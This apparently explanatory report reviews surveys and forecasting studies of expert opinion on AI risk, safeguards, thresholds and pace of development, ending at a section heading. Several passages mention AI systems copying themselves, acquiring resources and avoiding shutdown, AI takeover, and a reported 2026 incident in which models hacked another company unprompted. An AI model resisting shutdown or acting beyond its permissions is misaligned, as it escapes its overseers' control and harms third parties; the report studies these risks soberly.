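Asking people for their greatest worry produces much smaller percentages than asking them to judge each danger separately. In 2023, 86% of the respondents to Grace's survey thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. In 2024, only 8.8% of the answers to the London team's question named misinformation. Most of the other 91% named something else, which doesn't show that those respondents were unconcerned about misinformation. The 3% for existential risk has the same limitation. If 45 of 100 researchers give extinction at least a 10% chance and one in 15 of them names it as their greatest worry, only three of the 100 will do so.

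The Cybernews survey contains both kinds of question, so a difference in dates or populations can't explain the contrast there. More than four in ten respondents put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or higher, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. Yet when they chose the biggest risk of the next ten years, 37.9% picked human misuse and only 20.4% picked AI systems pursuing unintended goals. Nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

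The three surveys that asked about speed each used a different question.

| Survey | Question about speed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | Which rate of progress would make you most optimistic? | 35% slower, 27% current, 39% faster |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, summer 2024 | Should AI be developed as quickly as possible? | About 40% no, 29% yes |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | What should happen to the pace of frontier development? | 39.2% slow it, 15.7% suspend it, 25.5% keep it |

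The figures for support for slowing down in the first and last rows, 35% and 55%, are not directly comparable, though opinion may well have moved, given what happened in 2026. The 2023 question covered all AI progress, and a researcher could want faster progress on medical tools and slower progress on frontier models. The later survey had a different set of respondents, included a temporary halt as an option, and was about what should happen rather than what would make respondents optimistic.

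Question wording can make survey results differ widely even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 100 researchers have fixed opinions close to those that researchers held in 2023. Five want much slower progress, 30 somewhat slower, 27 the current speed, 22 somewhat faster and 16 much faster. Assume that only the first five would accept a halt and only the last 16 want the greatest possible speed.

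| Question | Yes | No | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should developers build AI as quickly as possible? | 16 | 84 | Researchers reject the race for speed |
| Should AI progress become faster? | 38 | 62 | Most researchers oppose faster AI |
| Should AI progress become slower? | 35 | 65 | Most researchers oppose a slowdown |
| Should AI development stop for a time? | 5 | 95 | Hardly any researchers want a pause |

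All four headlines are accurate, and they describe the same people. Supporters of restrictions could quote the first two and opponents the last two.

Grace and colleagues got very different forecasts from two similar questions. One random group estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and its combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. A second group, asked about every occupation instead of every task, gave an even chance by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The team can't explain the 69-year gap, but the second group had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may have made full automation seem harder. People could cite the same survey to argue for urgent restrictions, using the 2047 date, or to argue that there is plenty of time, using 2116.

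Asking the same 2023 question of a new sample from the same six venues would better test whether researchers have become more willing to slow down. AI Impacts already repeats most of its questions almost word for word to measure such changes.

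## Surveys in which experts rate specific safeguards

The Delphi panel expected "pragmatic" safeguards to reduce the risks considerably, but its organisers did not ask which ones. Three other surveys asked experts about specific safeguards one at a time. Respondents supported nearly all of them when the wording was general, but were less enthusiastic, or split, when a statement specified what a developer would have to do or give up. A fourth survey asked people who work on extinction risk where more money and effort should go.

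### Fifty practices for AI companies

In spring 2023, weeks after the pause letter, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI asked 92 specialists what companies trying to build AGI should do. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports the answers of the 51 who replied. About half worked for AI companies. Of the 33 who agreed to be named, 11 were at Google DeepMind.

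Respondents rated 50 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), with 0 for neither. The averages leave out anyone who answered "I don't know". The statement on assessing a model's risks before release had the highest average, 1.90, with 47 people strongly agreeing, three somewhat agreeing and one neutral.

The 50 practices scored 1.39 on average. Only one, notifying other AI companies before releasing a powerful model, failed to win majority support, with a score of 0.44. Experts almost unanimously supported safety restrictions in general, but their support was weaker for particular kinds of restriction.

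| What companies should do | Strongly agree | Somewhat agree | Neutral or don't know | Disagree | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place "appropriate safety restrictions" on powerful models | 42 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Release powerful models in stages | 25 | 22 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 |
| Not open-source powerful models unless they can show it is safe enough | 29 | 14 | 1 | 7 | 1.25 |
| Strongly consider giving access only through an interface the company controls | 23 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 1.19 |
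| Register large training runs with a state body | 19 | 21 | 6 | 5 | 1.06 |

Of the 51 respondents, 47 agreed with staged release and 50 with restrictions in general, but far fewer agreed strongly with staged release. Open release had almost the same average as staged release but more strong supporters and more opponents, as one might expect given the long argument over open weights. An average of about 1.3 can therefore reflect either mild agreement or a real dispute.

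### Why support weakens as measures become specific

People who strongly agree with the general statement support "appropriate" restrictions, but they may be picturing anything from blocking requests for malware to admitting only vetted companies. If 90 of 100 experts wanted some limit on access, but 30 supported only vetting users, 30 only releasing in stages and 30 only keeping the weights private, a survey would find 90% support for limits and 30% for each kind.

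Other statements contain similarly vague words. The statement that companies should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities scored 1.61, although respondents could disagree completely about which capabilities those are. None of the statements included a time frame for action, so some respondents may have been thinking of that year and others of the last years before AGI.

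Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording raised agreement, and call this "a feature, not a bug", because people can work out the details of a shared principle later. But they attribute the lower scores for methods of release to overly general statements, since the right method depends on the circumstances. The two explanations are compatible because a statement can specify a method without specifying which models need it. For example, an expert who wants staged release only for models with dangerous abilities can't fully agree with "Release powerful models in stages".

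Specific wording doesn't always reduce support. Paying outsiders to audit a model before release scored 1.80, and paying them to attack it in search of faults scored 1.76. Both are fairly concrete, but they leave the company free to decide what to do with the findings. Many lower-scoring practices limit what a company may release or require it to involve a rival or a government. A rule against releasing models much more capable than any existing one had the largest share of opponents, six of the 37 people who answered. Taken literally, that rule would prevent anyone from being the first to release a major advance.

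Expert agreement on a practice is also weak evidence that companies will follow it. At a workshop that Schuett and colleagues held during the survey, participants pointed out that a company might accept lower profits for safety only if its rivals did too. They also worried that competition law could prevent companies from cooperating, and that a company's record of the risks it had found could be used against it in court.

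### Company staff compared with others

Schuett and colleagues report that company staff agreed more strongly overall (1.54) than people in civil society (1.36) or academia (1.16), and that both differences were statistically significant. But the test pooled all the ratings, so one person could count up to 50 times, which makes a difference between small groups seem more certain than it is. The paper's averages for each practice also don't show the same gap between company staff and academics. Across all 50 practices, they average about 1.42 for company staff and 1.45 for academics.

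The groups did not differ significantly on any single practice, but the sample was too small to rule out a difference. It included 25 company respondents and about a dozen from each of the other two groups. In a group of 11, one person switching from strongly agree to strongly disagree would lower the average by more than a third of a point.

Some of the gaps between groups are large enough to justify a bigger study. Company staff rated notifying a government before a release at 0.55 on average, compared with 1.45 among academics and 1.00 in civil society. For registering large training runs, the averages were 0.87, 1.64 and 1.00. On pausing when a model shows dangerous capabilities, company staff averaged 1.36 and both other groups 1.91. But company staff gave the most support to letting researchers from rival companies examine a model before release, at 1.22 compared with 0.33 among academics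 and 0.17 in civil society. If these gaps are real, company staff prefer review by peers at other companies to government oversight.

### What should trigger a pause or bar a release

A threshold is a point, fixed in advance, beyond which a developer has to take further precautions. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements about thresholds on the same scale from −2 to 2. They invited 379 people, mostly from the network of AI experts that advises the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and 166 took part. Every question was optional, and only about 115 people answered the later ones.

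Respondents firmly rejected letting companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and, less firmly, letting governments do so (−0.42). They preferred panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). But they were evenly balanced (−0.03) on having governments and companies set thresholds together, for example with governments fixing the outer limits and companies the details. Experts can therefore agree that several bodies should be involved without agreeing on how to divide power between governments and companies. The statement about panels also did not specify who would decide if members disagreed.

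The questions about pausing and release used three kinds of threshold. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. A capability threshold specifies a capability and the safeguards that would be adequate for it. In this survey, a red line was a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| If a model exceeds a risk threshold, the company should examine it further before release | 1.49 |
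| If a model crosses a red line, the company should pause development and deployment | 1.27 |
| If a model exceeds a capability threshold and the company cannot provide adequate safeguards, it should pause | 0.83 |
| Capability thresholds should help determine whether to pause development | 0.50 |
| Because risk estimates are unreliable, a risk threshold should not be part of a strict rule, such as one that bars release | 0.00 |

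Pausing at a red line scored high almost by definition, because anyone who accepts that a capability is unacceptable whatever the safeguards has little reason to let development continue. The survey did not include the harder question of which capabilities belong in that category. Answers varied more on capability thresholds, which are closer to the decisions companies have to make. The statement that capability thresholds should help determine whether to pause was the second most divisive of the 98.

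The last statement in the table is hard to interpret because it combines a reason with a conclusion. Someone could disagree because they think risk estimates are reliable enough, or because they want a strict rule even though the estimates are poor. Even so, respondents readily agreed that a company should look again at a risky model (1.49), but as a group they had no clear view on whether the same finding should automatically stop its release (0.00).

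The most divisive statement, with an average rating of 0.28, was that some thresholds should depend on training computation. Respondents were more favourable (0.68) to using computation to choose which models need closer examination, as SB 1047 did in combination with cost. They agreed (1.20) that computation alone should not determine whether a system is unacceptably risky.

Private-sector respondents averaged −0.17 on using computation to choose which models to scrutinize, while everyone else averaged 0.79. They also leaned against separate thresholds for open models (−0.42 compared with 0.52) and were less supportive of notifying an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.50 compared with 1.33). Company staff also gave lower scores to notifying governments in 2023. Both results are weak evidence. The averages above are what groups of 12 and 33 people would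 produce, so the comparison probably left out most of the 166 participants. Schuett and colleagues looked for differences across 98 statements, and a few would probably appear by chance even if the two groups held the same views.

Some participants doubted that thresholds were a suitable tool at all, because nobody can yet measure the risks well enough. The questionnaire's statements covered only how to design thresholds, not whether to use them, so participants could raise this doubt in a comment, but it would not appear in the averages.

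### Which safeguards experts expect to work

In a third survey, experts judged whether safeguards would work, rather than whether companies should adopt them. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) invited 303 experts and received 76 complete responses. Three of the paper's six authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter. Respondents judged 27 measures against four risks taken from the European Union's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, threats to public health and safety such as biological and nuclear weapons, and harmful discrimination. They also picked the ten measures they thought would work best together.

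Almost two-thirds of respondents included outside audits before release in their ten choices, more than chose any other measure. Depending on the risk, 62–87% agreed that audits would be effective. Agreement was 70–91% for reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, 70–86% for risk assessments before release, and 66–75% for protecting whistleblowers. Each of these measures was chosen by more than 40% of respondents.

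Three measures did relatively poorly in both exercises: checking customers' identities before giving them access, making a model "unlearn" a dangerous ability, and sharing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. More respondents considered these measures technically infeasible than any others, though only 7–9% did. A few other measures ranked differently when respondents could choose only ten. Banning high-stakes uses ranked higher in combination than alone, while access for outside researchers ranked lower. Uuk and colleagues caution that respondents may have answered the long questionnaire inconsistently.

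The survey broke down experts' choices by field of expertise and found strong support for audits, incident reporting and risk assessments across the fields. It did not compare respondents by employer, and the sample would hardly have allowed it, since people from industry made up 17% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered (six people). At least 91% of respondents considered every measure feasible, but the respondents included very few of the people who would have to carry the measures out.

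The experts explained their doubts in about 120 pages of written comments. Several thought that staged release would miss harms that appear only among large numbers of users, and that a criminal could wait for the final stage. Identity checks are hard to apply to models that people run on their own machines, and a foreign intelligence service could evade them. With further training, a user might restore an ability that unlearning had removed. Some experts doubted that companies under competitive pressure would halt development after crossing a red line. Experts objected even to audits, the most popular measure, saying that evaluators lack standard methods for many risks and that auditors may not be independent.

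Many respondents also thought that a safeguard suited to one risk would do little against another. Filtering a model's inputs and outputs can catch the genetic sequence of a virus more easily than a subtle bias against some job applicants. The share of respondents who agreed that filtering would be effective ranged from 51% to 84% depending on the risk, so any single ranking of safeguards is misleading.

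The answers also don't show how large an effect the experts expected. An expert could agree that a measure would "effectively reduce" a risk whether they expected it to remove a tenth of the risk or half of it. In an earlier exercise, Uuk and colleagues had asked 15 people at a conference to rate how effective 37 measures would be. No measure received a rating of "extremely effective" from a majority.

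### Effective is not the same as worth requiring

Uuk and colleagues asked respondents to imagine that each measure was a legal duty that companies carried out properly under a capable regulator. Several respondents objected that these conditions might not hold. The instruction allowed respondents to judge a safeguard separately from how well it would be enforced, but legislators have to consider both, as well as cost, which the survey did not cover.

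An expert can honestly rate a measure as effective in a survey and still oppose a law requiring it, as the formula from the start of the report shows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and would cause a loss of 100. The expert thinks the measure would remove 30% of that risk if a competent regulator enforced it, which is a benefit of 3. But the expert sees only a one-in-three chance of good enforcement and expects no benefit without it, so the expected benefit is 1. If the measure's drawbacks amount to 2, they outweigh that benefit.

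Some respondents thought that registering large training runs would not directly reduce the risks, but would teach regulators about the industry and make later rules easier to introduce. They might give registration a low score for effectiveness and still support a law requiring it.

Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that a high rating is not necessarily an endorsement, but conclude that regulation should mandate independent audits and incident reporting. Their results are relevant to that conclusion but don't establish it, because nobody asked the experts to compare the benefits with the costs. The 2023 survey has a similar limit. Its questions were about what companies "should" do, and someone who strongly agrees that companies should commission audits may want them to do so voluntarily. Of the 51 respondents, 50 thought companies should commission outside audits at least before releasing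 a powerful model. California's SB 1047 would have required outside audits every year, but the law that passed in 2025 left audits out.

### Priorities at the Summit on Existential Security

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the study of extinction risks, surveyed attendees before the event. The 59 people in the published results gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The median answer to the broadest extinction question in the 2023 survey by Grace's team was 5%. The summit's attendees had chosen to work on such dangers, so their higher estimate is not surprising.

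Respondents rated whether the community working on extinction risk should give each danger fewer or more resources, again on a scale from −2 to 2. The clearest priority was preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to establish a permanent dictatorship, which averaged 0.78. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more work on it. Takeover by an AI whose aims differ from its makers' averaged −0.14. Respondents who expected at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on AI takeover, while those who expected AGI later leaned clearly towards less.

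Even this group, which feared AI, did not favor more resources for every kind of safety work. When asked to choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, respondents most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States. Technical safety research came tenth of 14, with 15%. Respondents who didn't choose a field may still consider it important but think it already gets enough. One critic also suggested that respondents understood the question differently, with some imagining a growing budget and voting to increase everything, while others assumed a fixed budget and had to cut something.

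People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of the risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in expected dates account for roughly 6% of the variation in the risk estimates. With 59 attendees, the correlation falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

Several critics objected to who was invited. One estimated that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking about AI safety and extinction risk, mostly the part close to the effective altruism movement. The same critic complained that attendees named work on human takeovers as a priority after receiving memos in which prominent members of the community argued for more of it. The organisers accepted that the group was selected, but replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. Another critic listed five schools of thought that differ from the one said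 to dominate the meeting, including those of pause campaigners and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee thought about half of the five were decently represented.

The list of priorities did not include a pause or slowdown. One respondent wrote that it deserved a category of its own and should get "much more". Because the category was missing, the survey did not measure how many other respondents would have agreed.

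## Forecasters and AI specialists try to resolve their disagreement

Attendees of the February 2026 summit thought human extinction or disempowerment was far more likely than the AI researchers surveyed by Grace's team did. A survey can't explain such a gap. Since 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute has tried to explain such gaps by having people with opposing forecasts argue with each other and asking them what evidence would change their minds.

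### The tournament of 2022

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI forecast threats to humanity. They worked on the questions together and had incentives to share persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that, by the end, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a lesser catastrophe caused by AI, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The specialists were also more worried about nuclear and biological risks, but the gap was widest for AI.

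The groups often disagreed less about the near future. The specialists expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. This five-year difference probably does not explain the eightfold difference in their estimates of extinction risk.

Critics of the tournament suspected that the debate had been too shallow. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI extinction. Others complained that few of the specialists knew machine learning well and that discussion had faded over the months. The institute designed a smaller, more intensive study to test whether the critics were right.

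### Eight weeks of argument

The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. It ran in April and May 2023 with 22 people. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of them.

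The organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so the camps are much further apart than specialists and superforecasters are in general. The study can help explain a deep disagreement, but it can't show how common such disagreements are.

The sceptics read background material on AI risk and could question experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Everyone debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a call with a member of the other camp, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

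The forecasters and AI specialists estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

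Even this small convergence had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had taken AI risk more seriously than expected after the release of GPT-4. The camps also remained far apart when the question was changed to whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years. Their medians were 32% and 1%, so they were not merely arguing about whether a few people would survive in remote places.

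The study gives fairly good evidence that the camps had not misunderstood each other. At the end, each camp listed the other's best arguments, and these lists mostly matched what the other camp had written. The sceptics made one notable omission, which a reader pointed out under the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary. They left out the first claim on the concerned camp's own list, that survival requires many things to go right.

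Participants in adversarial collaborations also commonly fail to convert their opponents. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

### How to score a crux

The organisers wanted to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a participant's view of the larger question. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas, nearly all about events before 2030. Every two weeks the organisers turned the most promising ideas into forecasting questions, and participants spent about ten minutes on each question. The best of these became longer questions that took about an hour each.

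An invented example shows how the scoring worked. A concerned forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 1%. Each estimates how likely the answer to a crux is to be yes, and what the risk would be in that case. The organisers then calculate the risk if the answer is no, because the two possibilities have to average out to the present forecast:

(chance of yes × risk if yes) + (chance of no × risk if no) = risk now.

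If the concerned forecaster thinks yes and no are equally likely and would raise their estimate of the risk from 20% to 28% after a yes, they must lower it to 12% after a no, because the two estimates must average to the current one.

| | Concerned | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 20% | 1% |
| Chance of yes | 50% | 10% |
| Risk if yes | 28% | 5.5% |
| Risk if no | 12% | 0.5% |
| Average change in forecast | 8 points | 0.9 points |
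| Share of the most they could learn | 4% | 11% |

The last row is closest to the score that Rosenberg and colleagues call the value of information. That score measures changes in a forecast on a logarithmic scale, because going from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles a risk and may matter more than going from 15% to 18%. It then compares the result with what the person would learn by finding out for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. By this measure, the sceptic learns more from the crux than the other person does, even though the sceptic's forecast moves by less than a percentage point on average.

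A separate score measures whether the answer would bring two people's views closer. They are now 19 points apart, and would be 22.5 points apart after a yes or 11.5 after a no. The method weights these outcomes using a compromise between their two estimates of how likely a yes is, the geometric mean of the odds. Their odds of 1 to 1 and 1 to 9 give 1 to 3, or a 25% chance. The expected gap is then 0.25 × 22.5 + 0.75 × 11.5 = 14.25 points, a quarter less than now.

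The gap narrows in this example only because the two disagree about how likely a yes is. If both had put it at 50%, or both at 10%, the expected gap would have stayed at exactly 19 points, because a consistent forecaster can't expect new evidence to push their own forecast in a known direction. A useful crux is therefore one whose answer will surprise at least one side. The study's score also uses logarithms here, so its results differ a little from plain subtraction, but the same reasoning applies.

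### The best cruxes found

The question that did most to bring the camps together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Counting its short and long versions together, the question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant.

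Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect of the METR question with two participants they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.20% and would barely change that whatever METR found. Yael put it at 22.9% and would raise it to 30.5% if the answer were yes or lower it to 19.4% if it were no. Learning the answer would be expected to remove about 5% of their disagreement, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between them.

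The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake, going from 0.1% to 1% if METR found these abilities, but thought there was only a 1% chance of that. Most of the expected convergence therefore comes from the concerned camp becoming slightly less worried if METR hasn't found them by 2030. The camps would then be closer, but still far apart.

The two camps otherwise cared about different evidence. The most informative question for the concerned camp was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk. Learning the answer would, in expectation, widen the gap between a typical concerned participant and a typical sceptic by about 10%, because most sceptics would ignore it. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the probability of extinction from AI at 5% or more. Rosenberg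 and colleagues doubt that participants were simply deferring to these experts and forecasters. They think it more likely that participants assumed people whose reasoning they trust would change their minds only if something persuasive had happened.

Several popular topics were nearly useless as cruxes. Neither faster American economic growth nor a partisan split over AI would have changed the median forecast in either camp. Forecasts would have changed little if an AI solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics by 2030. The median concerned participant put the risk at 20% if that happened and about 24% if it did not, while the median sceptic put it at 0.12% and 0.10%.

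On average, no question about 2030 could have moved the sceptics' forecasts far. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can consistently see at most a one-in-ten chance of later putting it at 1%, because a one-in-ten chance of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. The group may also have missed better questions, or people may have read the same question differently. For example, when asked about an AI that resists being shut down, a worried person may picture it defying a government, while a sceptic may picture a program that technically meets the definition.

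The answers were also unstable. One question was about two successive AI disasters, the second killing at least 100,000 people or doing at least $10 billion of damage. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37% if these disasters happened. In the version that took an hour, the figure was 17%, which was lower than the figure if they did not happen. With 11 people in each camp, chance could easily explain the ranking of most of the cruxes.

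### What has happened to the dated questions

Nearly all the questions have a 2030 deadline, but the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is already relevant to two of them. One was whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an expensive model of its own after the model had sought power, which could include hacking on the model's own initiative. The median sceptic put the chance of this at 5%, and the median concerned participant put it at 30%. OpenAI's models did hack another company without being told to, but OpenAI paused training, which is not clearly the same as disabling a model.

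The other is the METR question. The break-in doesn't settle it, because no model copied itself and the question requires an evaluator to conclude that models have all three abilities.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The camps were much closer on some longer-term forecasts. Sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned camp an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. The two camps also gave similar chances that AI would eventually do severe harm, defined as extinction, a halving of the population, or a fall in typical well-being below 4 on a scale of 10.

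| When AI first does severe harm | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

This agreement deserves limited weight, because nobody has a record of forecasting as far ahead as 2700 and the broader definition counts a miserable surveillance state as well as extinction. The two groups also disagree about timing, which matters for policy. The median date for AI replacing humanity as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics. Someone who expects this to take four centuries has little reason to stop a training run this year, even if they expect things to end badly.

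The sceptics expected such a long delay after AI had mastered most mental work because they thought some important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and that machines would be slower to master physical work. They also saw a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, because of its cost or a collective decision. The concerned camp put that chance at 4%, which partly explains why the sceptics were less worried.

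### Different habits of reasoning

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that much of the remaining disagreement was a difference in worldview. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that elaborate theories about the future tend to fail, while the concerned camp started from the fact that, historically, the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others.

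A participant called Teshi said the two camps start from different defaults. Sceptics list the things that must all go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply the probabilities, while the concerned camp lists the things that must all go right for humanity to survive. If either list has five independent conditions, each with a 50% chance of being met, the chance that all five are met is about 3%. The estimated risk of extinction is then about 3% using the sceptics' list and about 97% using the concerned camp's.

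Readers of the institute's summary disputed the word "worldview". One pointed out that nobody had checked whether the concerned participants trust long theoretical arguments in general or only about AI, which could be special pleading. Another thought the subject explained their reliance on theory, because anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory of why it will happen, while an opponent can point to the past. A third replied that needing a theory doesn't make it more likely to be true, and that its failure to persuade forecasters chosen for their accuracy should count against it.

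That last argument depends on whether the superforecasters are also accurate about the distant future. They earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical questions that closed within two years. Their accuracy may carry over to a question about 2100, but nobody has shown that it does.

### The pilot on automated research

In 2025 the institute worked with METR on a pilot study of a narrower dispute about whether AI that can do AI research would dramatically speed up progress, and what would follow if it did. The 18 participants were ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI. Only one of the eight had a doctorate in computer science, so they were experts only in a loose sense.

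The main question was whether, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would advance as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The organisers measured progress by "effective compute", which combines the computing power used for a model with improvements in method. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and better methods get twice as much from each unit, effective compute has grown fourfold.

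The experts' median probability for such a threefold acceleration was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. When participants supposed that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5% and 18%. This evidence would therefore close most of the gap, almost entirely because the superforecasters would raise their estimates. Success on research tasks lasting a day would have changed their estimates little, since many already expected it by 2027.

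The two groups disagreed, however, on the questions about society. The experts' median forecast was above 18% for each of four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The superforecasters' medians were all below 0.5%. When asked to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration, both groups raised their forecasts by similar proportions, so the gap remained. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform the physical economy. The superforecasters were divided on whether it meant AGI had arrived, and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme events.

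Eighteen people are too few to establish a general pattern, and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude. Still, the result resembles that of the 2023 study. Evidence about what AI can do might resolve disagreement about the pace of research but not about danger.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Small groups can't show what specialists as a whole think, or how their views change. Since mid-2025 the institute has regularly surveyed a larger panel of AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, and has asked members of the public the same questions.

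The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that repeated a question from the previous summer. Panellists assigned probabilities to levels of impact that AI might have by 2040, from a "technology of the decade", like credit cards, to a change comparable with the rise of humans. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast. More of the rest raised their forecasts than lowered them.

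Experts disagree with each other and are also individually uncertain. Among those who answered twice, 53% now thought the most likely outcome was a "technology of the century", like electricity. But experts gave that outcome an average probability of only 35%. If everyone had been certain of their best guess, the average would have been close to 53%, so even experts who shared a best guess were unsure of it.

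The panel also shows that superforecasters aren't always more sceptical than experts about AI. They expected AGI slightly earlier than the experts did (2047 against 2050, if it comes this century). In the June 2026 wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median expert said 62%. Superforecasters may still consider extinction less likely than experts do.

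In the same wave, experts forecast the likelihood of a far larger catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. They gave separate forecasts for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

| Median expert's chance of such a catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
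|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of a catastrophe on that scale to AI under rapid progress, and about 30% under slow progress. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before the death toll reached 10%.

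A legally imposed slowdown might reduce risk by less than the fall from 10% to 2% in the bottom row. Progress could be slow because the methods stop working for everyone, whereas a legal limit might hold back only those who obey it.

### A share of votes is not a probability

A different question in the panel's first wave, about three scenarios for 2030, led to a public correction. In the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that even the "slow" scenario assumed a lot of progress. It included AI that could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots that could load a dishwasher. Respondents could not choose a scenario with less progress, and Bouchard thought this would raise their expectations.

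Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the panel report, replied that respondents had to pick the best-matching scenario, so the slow scenario also covered any slower progress. He added that some panellists thought AI had already reached that scenario. His reply answers the complaint about the missing option, but only a test with different wording could resolve the worry about anchoring.

Bouchard also objected that the institute had reported the answers as probabilities. It had said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress, but the survey had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win, and nobody can work out the second number from the first alone.

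Suppose an expert thinks there is a 30% chance of rapid progress, and that everyone on the panel will recognise it if it comes. The vote for "rapid" will then be either 100% or 0%. An expert who averages those outcomes, weighted by their chances, will answer 30%, the same as the probability, while one who gives the most likely result will answer 0%. The survey results didn't show which kind of answer people had given. Murphy defended the use of probabilities, citing research on questions settled by a group's later judgement, but agreed that the report should have explained this. By 2 December 2025, after further argument from a forum writer called titotal, the institute had changed the text to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

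The error doesn't affect the June 2026 catastrophe forecasts, because each is conditional on one scenario or the other. But because of the error, multiplying those forecasts by 23% and 28% wouldn't give a valid overall risk. The panel's 2026 question about AGI avoids the problem because it is directly about the probability that most panellists will agree AGI exists.

### From forecasts of risk to views on restrictions

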